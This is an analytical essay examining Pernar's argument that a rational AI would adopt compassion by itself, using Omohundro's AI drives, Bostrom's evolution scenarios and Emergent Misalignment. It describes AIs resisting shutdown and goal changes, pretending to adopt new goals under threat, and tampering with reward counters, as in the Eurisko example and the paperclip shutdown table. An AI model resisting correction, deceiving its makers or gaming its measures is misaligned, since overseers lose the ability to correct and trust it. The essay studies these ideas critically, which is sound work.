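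He also called his values "unobjectionable", which led to a dispute with Tyler. Tyler argued that an agent that wants every atom in the universe for its own purposes will object to any rival's values, because the rival is made of atoms. But Pernar meant values that don't automatically lead to one's own extinction, while Tyler meant values to which no agent has a rational objection. Tyler's example is decisive by his own standard.

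The atom-hungry agent is also a problem for the plan to compromise. If it demands everything and its neighbour asks only for enough to live on, a compromise halfway between them rewards the agent for demanding more. A compromise that minimises opposition may be even worse, because a weak agent can't oppose much.

Adelene Dawner, another commenter, pointed out that compassion isn't universal even among humans. Pernar replied that lacking it reflected poorly on a person's rationality. He noted that psychiatrists call antisocial personality a disorder, and that sight is an advantage even though some people are born blind. A critic objected that the same argument could be used to defend any creed. A believer could say that every sufficiently rational mind will recognise the one true religion, and diagnose everyone else with "Unbeliever Disorder".

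We can test the advantage of sight without assuming it, for instance by asking people to cross a cluttered room. Pernar needs a comparable test for compassion. The same critic suggested that a lack of compassion might have been useful in the Stone Age, for fighting other tribes and rising within one's own. The critic also recalled that Thrasymachus, Socrates' opponent in Plato's *Republic*, asked how a just man can do better than an unjust one who acts justly whenever it benefits him. At most, Pernar's evidence shows that compassionate behaviour often benefits the person who practises it, and Thrasymachus' unjust man would behave compassionately on those occasions too.

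### Do values need a further reason?

In a blog passage that a reader quoted, Pernar counters that moral relativists are inconsistent. He argues that if all values are relative, the values they want to give an AI are "utterly whimsical", and he asks what reason they have for wanting them at all.

The reader accepted the description. They said biology and evolution could explain where their values came from, but the values were now their own and they needed "no further reason" to act on them. They would build a machine that was very good at doing things they liked. They added that, fortunately for everyone else, they cared a lot about other people's wishes. Pernar replied that anyone without unobjectionable values would end up as "a deluded self serving optimizer".

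The reader is right that no theory of the universe will make a parent's wish for their children to be safe more reasonable. Pernar's first premise, the desire to exist, is also something evolution happened to give us, so if the origin of a value makes it whimsical, that premise is whimsical too.

His question is harder to answer when other people have to live with the machine. Someone may build it because it has their values, but that gives nobody else a reason to accept it. Tyler remarked that a Joe Bloggs might program in his own preferences, and most people would not want to live under his machine. But this is a problem of fairness between people who want different things, and they can look for a fair procedure without first proving that one set of values is universal. Yudkowsky's CEV is an attempt at such a procedure.

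### Continued co-existence and the trolley

Tyler found "ensure continued co-existence" vague and suggested that Pernar work through some trolley problems in public. Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) is the standard discussion of these cases. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a heavy man into its path, killing him.

Some trolley cases have clear answers under Pernar's goal. A bystander who could stop the trolley by pulling a brake would have to pull it, even if the five were strangers or enemies. Nobody may push the man for fun. The bystander's own life has no special weight, because concern for oneself now equals concern for others. But whether to push the man to save the five depends on what "co-existence" means.

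| Reading of the goal | Push the man? |
|---|---|
| Keep as many individuals alive as possible | Yes |
| Never end anyone else's existence | No |
| Keep humanity in existence | Makes no difference |
| Choose what provokes the least opposition | Depends on who counts |

On the last reading, five people oppose inaction and one opposes being pushed. If everyone who might someday stand near a trolley also has a say, the answer could be the opposite.

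An engineer has to settle this question. *Human errors, human values* discusses a logic, published by two computer scientists in 2009, that a computer could use to justify not pushing. The post's author would say this cripples a reasoning system with human irrationality. Both sides could say they were ensuring continued co-existence, so the phrase wouldn't help them decide.

A variant in which the bystander is heavy enough to stop the trolley is more awkward for Pernar, because on the first reading the bystander should jump. An agent that began by preferring its own existence would then have derived a goal that requires its death. The agent that jumps would not benefit even if, as Pernar could argue, such sacrifices make the world safer for everyone.

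### Tyler's evolutionary ethics

Tyler was one of Pernar's sharpest critics but also his nearest ally. He agreed that morality has an objective basis and thought nature favours some moral systems over others. He didn't expect one true morality, because he thought several systems might do equally well.

He proposed a thought experiment in which we run the history of life again from the start. If very different moralities emerge each time, the relativists are right, and if similar ones emerge, the objectivists are. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould would have expected the first result and his colleague Simon Conway Morris the second. Tyler expected there to be a lot of truth in Conway Morris's view, but thought chance would also play some role.

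Tyler borrowed the phrase "God's utility function" from Richard Dawkins, who used it for whatever living things look designed to maximise. Dawkins's answer was the survival of genes. Tyler based his own on the physicist Roderick Dewar's maximum entropy principle, that systems driven by a flow of energy tend to settle into states that produce entropy, or disperse energy, as fast as they can. Tyler thought a superintelligence could depart from this goal for a while if natural selection acted only weakly on it, and he called such a machine "handicapped".

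Yudkowsky asked Tyler to imagine that nearly all organisms except humans prefer to lie in permanent bliss while machines look after them. He then asked why this would have any bearing on morality, instead of being a sad fact about alien psychology. Tyler answered that it would be a fact about morality in that world, if morality means the values creatures hold, and that Yudkowsky could call it something else if he preferred.

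This makes Tyler's position easier to defend than Pernar's, since Tyler predicts which values will spread and doesn't need to show that anyone ought to hold them. But his theory is less comforting, because nothing about dispersing energy favours compassion. Tyler allowed that human morals might turn out to be an "early negative moral mutation" that causes our descendants to fail.

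## Whether a rational AI would become compassionate by itself

In Pernar's essay, an AI with a badly worded goal turns the solar system into computronium, so engineers must word the goal very carefully. By November 2009 he was much less worried. A LessWrong reader asked whether he was claiming that unfriendly AI is not a problem. He answered "Not exactly," since compassion would emerge as a subgoal, but then said that unfriendly AI "will not be a problem". He expected any AI with more than human abilities to treat a goal without compassion as potentially irrational and reinterpret it.

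This is the largest change in his view of AI. In the essay, a machine given a bad goal carries it out exactly, but in 2009 Pernar argued that a rational machine would correct its makers' mistake. If he was right in 2009, engineers could worry less about the goal and concentrate on making the machine rational, but if he was wrong, anyone who relied on his argument would drop the precaution his essay recommended.

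### The counterfeit-utility argument

The argument comes from a short blog post that a reader copied into the debate. It has two assumptions and a conclusion:

- **A:** Compassion is a universal value.
- **B:** AIs have a basic drive to avoid counterfeit utility.
- **Conclusion:** An AI with more than human abilities would dismiss any utility function that conflicts with compassion, because it would recognise it as counterfeit.

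For A, Pernar relied on his derivation of compassion from the wish to exist. For B, he cited *The basic AI drives* (2008) by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. An agent gets counterfeit utility when it scores high on its measure of success without achieving the success that the measure stands for. For example, a student who buys the exam answers gets good marks without learning anything.

Pernar agreed with Robin that no argument could persuade every possible mind, but replied that the AIs people build on purpose are a small subset of possible minds. He argued that such an AI would have a utility function and be able to improve itself. Improving itself would require it to be rational, and rationality would give it Omohundro's drives. It would then have to question the sanity of anyone who gave it a goal without compassion.

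### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro calls these tendencies drives because sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will have them unless something explicitly counteracts them. His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It will resist being unplugged because it can't win games while unplugged. It has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, since more computing power and money would help it win. It also has a reason to improve its own design, since a better algorithm would help it in every later game.

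Omohundro (2009) explains in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, why such a machine would also become more rational. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up anywhere better. Competitors can exploit preferences like these, so a machine that examines itself will try to remove them. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that can't be exploited in this way behaves as if it were maximising expected utility.

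The robot has to track whether it is winning, so it has an internal register that counts its victories. If its goal is to maximize the number in the register, it can increase the number and stop playing. But if its goal is to win actual games, changing the register doesn't help, and it will protect the register from tampering. Omohundro says the outcome depends on how the designers formulate the utility function.

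Something similar happened in Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by changing its own rules. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy recounts how one rule searched for highly rated rules and added its own name to the list of rules that had proposed them. It soon had a very high rating, though it had contributed nothing. To prevent this, Lenat put the rating code where Eurisko couldn't modify it.

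Yampolskiy doubts that intelligence alone would stop a machine from cheating its own measure, and considers the matter unsolved, though many people expect an advanced machine to choose not to cheat. Theoretical work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring suggests that a machine that seeks only a reward signal would readily fool its own senses to get it. Assumption B therefore holds only for some designs.

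*AI prediction case study 5* raises a more general doubt about the drives. Humans are intelligent, yet they aren't expected utility maximisers and don't often try to become more rational. Further assumptions are needed to show that AIs in general would have the drives, not just that they could. A LessWrong reader similarly complained that Omohundro's wording doesn't clearly separate what AIs will inevitably do from what their designers should make sure they do.

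### Counterfeit by whose standard?

Even if we grant both assumptions, the conclusion doesn't follow. In Omohundro's sense, utility is counterfeit when it departs from the agent's own goal. A chess robot that tampers with its register gains counterfeit utility because its goal is to win at chess. If it wins real games while ignoring a drowning child, it behaves badly, but its utility is genuine. Pernar uses "counterfeit" for a goal that conflicts with a universal value, and Omohundro's drive gives the robot no reason to check its goal against that value.

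Yampolskiy's list of human activities that produce counterfeit utility, taken from Omohundro, includes sex with contraception. Sexual pleasure evolved because it led to children, and couples who use contraception get the pleasure without the children. Many of them know this and are untroubled by it, because they never adopted reproductive success as their own goal. Robin, crediting another critic, Kaj Sotala, likewise argued against Pernar that people can see that their values differ from what evolution selected for without feeling any need to change those values.

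Pernar answered that if compassion is a condition of our existence, we would contradict ourselves by not aligning with it. But an agent contradicts itself only if it wants to exist above all and knowingly ignores what its existence requires. A paperclip maximizer wants paperclips above all, so it would not contradict itself by ignoring compassion.

His argument works better for a machine with a different kind of goal. Suppose engineers build an AI to do whatever they would approve of on reflection, and give it written instructions as a rough guide. If the instructions leave out compassion by mistake, the machine has a good reason to reinterpret them, since following them literally would earn it a high score but disappoint its makers. In this case, reinterpreting the instructions does prevent counterfeit utility. But the engineers had to give the machine that goal and care about compassion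 themselves.

### The paperclip maximizer, step by step

We can follow the argument through a machine that wants only paperclips:

1. It improves its own design, because a better machine makes more paperclips.
2. It works out exactly what its goal is, so that later versions will pursue the same goal.
3. It makes sure its paperclip counter is accurate and ignores plans that only raise the count.
4. It studies people and learns that they value compassion. Perhaps it also accepts Pernar's proof that compassion is universal.
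5. It decides that its goal is counterfeit and adopts a compassionate one.

Omohundro's drives explain the first three steps, and curiosity about its surroundings could explain the fourth. In the fifth, the machine would have to change its goal. It would judge that change by its current goal of making paperclips, and a compassionate successor would make fewer of them because it would leave cities and forests standing.

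Omohundro predicts that the machine would refuse. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he calls the utility function the most precious part of a system and says that a chess robot would resist anyone who tried to make it care about checkers too, because it would then play less chess. A machine would resist being given compassion as a new goal for the same reason. The drive to protect one's goal and the drive to avoid counterfeit utility come from the same reasoning, so Pernar can't easily accept one without the other.

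Pernar could reply that compassion emerges as a subgoal and leaves the paperclip goal unchanged. This avoids the conflict, but the machine then treats people well only as long as that produces more paperclips. The reply also leaves the machine with nothing to reinterpret.

Omohundro allows some exceptions. A machine might delete part of its utility function to save storage space, or have an odd goal that refers to its own contents. Carl Shulman suggested a more important exception to him. A machine might add a desire for revenge to its goals and reveal this to an enemy, because a threat is more credible when the enemy can see that the machine would enjoy carrying it out. Omohundro later added that a poor machine might take payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated one might accept a partial change to its goals to avoid destruction.

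Suppose, using invented numbers, that the paperclip maximizer expects to make 1,000,000 paperclips if people leave it running. Its makers threaten to shut it down unless it adopts a goal that also gives weight to human welfare. With that goal, it would make 400,000.

| Chance of shutdown if it refuses | Expected paperclips if it refuses | If it changes its goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 | 400,000 | Change |
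| 60% | 400,000 | 400,000 | Indifferent |
| 10% | 900,000 | 400,000 | Refuse |

This is the closest that Omohundro's theory comes to Pernar's conclusion. The change could outlast the threat, since the machine would protect its new goal as carefully as the old one. But the makers must be strong enough to threaten the machine and able to check that it has really changed, or it could pretend. A more intelligent machine is usually harder to threaten and better at pretending, so greater intelligence makes the change less likely, whereas Pernar expects intelligence to bring compassion. The new goal also depends on who makes the threat, and they might demand revenge or advertising instead of compassion.

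Omohundro, whom Pernar cites for assumption B, expected the net effect of the drives to be "quite negative" unless designers put concern for others into the utility function and society supported it with laws. He therefore wanted engineers to choose an AI's goal carefully, as Pernar had in his own essay.

### One AI or many

Pernar's evidence for compassion comes from creatures that evolved among others like themselves. Whether it applies to AIs depends partly on whether one or a few AIs gain control quickly (a hard takeoff) or many develop and interact over a long time (a soft takeoff).

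One reader defended Pernar by quoting a remark that his argument is valid in a soft takeoff, while in a hard takeoff "we simply get a paperclip maximizer". The reader attributed the remark to Pernar, who replied that it came from Sotala's online journal. Pernar didn't say whether he accepted the restriction to soft takeoffs, and his claim about "any AI that can be considered transhuman" doesn't include it.

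Pernar needs the restriction, though, because natural selection favours cooperation only where there are others to cooperate with and where those who refuse do worse. A single AI that has taken control faces no such pressure. Someone asked Pernar whether he was assuming that the AI would need help from others to get what it wanted. He replied with his derivation from the preference for existence, which doesn't answer the question.

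Another critic thought that even a soft takeoff wouldn't help. An AI that keeps improving itself would have no reason to tolerate rivals, because they could offer it nothing that it couldn't do itself. But an AI could gain from a partner even if it did everything better. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on surgery. The surgeon can't turn the secretary's salary and office into a second surgeon, though, whereas an AI that can copy itself may be able to do something very similar. In that case, a partner would be worth keeping only if it produced more than a copy would with the same resources.

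One reader pointed out that even if AIs learned to cooperate, they would never need compassion for humans if humans never seriously got in their way. People cooperate on an enormous scale, including to raise and kill billions of chickens. To protect humans, AIs' concern would have to extend to beings that can neither help nor hurt them, and selection for cooperation doesn't explain why it would.

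### Bostrom's case against trusting evolution

Pernar assumes that long competition will favour what we value. Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, calls a similar assumption the "Panglossian view" and gives two reasons to doubt it. First, evolution's record of producing minds, language and reason looks good partly because only planets where evolution produced minds have anyone to observe it. Even if life died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, any observers would live on one of the others and see a long series of successes. Second, even if progress was almost inevitable in the past, it may not continue.

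Bostrom describes two ways things could go wrong without a sudden catastrophe. Both involve "uploads", minds running on computers that can copy themselves. In the first, uploads save effort by hiring specialised modules to handle arithmetic, language and eventually their own decisions. Uploads that keep doing these things themselves are less efficient, and competitors replace them. The result might be a rich and intelligent society in which nobody is conscious. In the second, the workers remain conscious but do only dull work, because those who spend time on music, friendship or play fall behind.

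A small difference in copying rates would be enough for hard-working uploads to become the majority. Suppose 1 upload in 100 gives up all leisure and doubles its numbers in each round of copying, while the others multiply theirs by 1.8. The ratio of workers to the rest then grows by a factor of about 1.11 per round. After 44 rounds the workers are half the population, and after 88 they are 99 percent of it. Bostrom thinks uploads might double in days or less. At three days a round, 88 rounds would take less than nine months.

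Bostrom thinks play and art might survive as displays of fitness, like a peacock's tail. But he considers this unreliable, since future minds could hire auditors to inspect one another directly, just as lenders already trust bank statements more than designer suits. He argues only that we have no good reason to rule out either scenario, and doesn't predict that either will happen.

Bostrom argues that if evolution is heading that way, only a singleton could stop it, meaning a single agent or authority strong enough to prevent any rival from arising. A singleton could tax outsourcing, subsidise minds that enjoy life and ban the most dangerous kinds of agent. One country acting alone would fail, because its policy would make it less productive than its neighbours and selection would then work against it.

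For Bostrom, a singleton could be a democratic world government, a benevolent superintelligence, or a widely shared moral code that secures its own enforcement. If all advanced minds came to share and enforce Pernar's compassion, they would form a singleton of the third kind. The disagreement is then about whether such a code arises by itself or someone has to establish it before competition makes that too difficult.

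### Pernar's reply

CronDAS argued to Pernar that humanity could in principle "form a singleton and end evolution". Pernar called this "the typical Bostromian reply". He said that other scholars saw evolution differently, and that nobody could ignore a force of nature forever, with or without advanced AI. He wanted humanity to stay close enough to evolution's path to survive for a very long time.

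According to wedrifid, conforming to evolution would matter for about another 40 years, until someone built a general AI. After that, humans would be unable to compete whatever they did. Their only plausible chance would be a system that dominated all competition and let them live because its makers had programmed it to. Pernar said this reminded him of religious believers who ignore global warming because they expect the end of the world.

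The comparison is unfair to wedrifid, who wanted people to act before the AI arrived. Pernar's appeal to forces of nature doesn't refute Bostrom either, because a singleton of Bostrom's kind changes which agents selection favours, much as laws against robbery make robbery less rewarding. Pernar would have had a better case if he had asked how long a singleton could last, since its institutions might decay from within or it might meet an alien civilisation that had never restrained itself. He told wedrifid that a detailed critique of Bostrom was "upcoming", but none has turned up.

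### Evidence from language models

Language models' values seem to depend heavily on how people train them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025), a capable model trained to write insecure code without warning the user began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model's ability to reason didn't prevent narrow training from making its behaviour worse elsewhere, though Pernar could reply that it wasn't rational enough to recognise the value of compassion.

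Today's models resemble Pernar's agents only in part. They can reason about ethics, they work in large groups and they help develop their successors. But they have no explicit utility function that they inspect and protect, and companies decide how to train them and which ones to keep. Their selection is therefore closer to dog breeding than to natural selection, and it favours whatever developers and customers reward.
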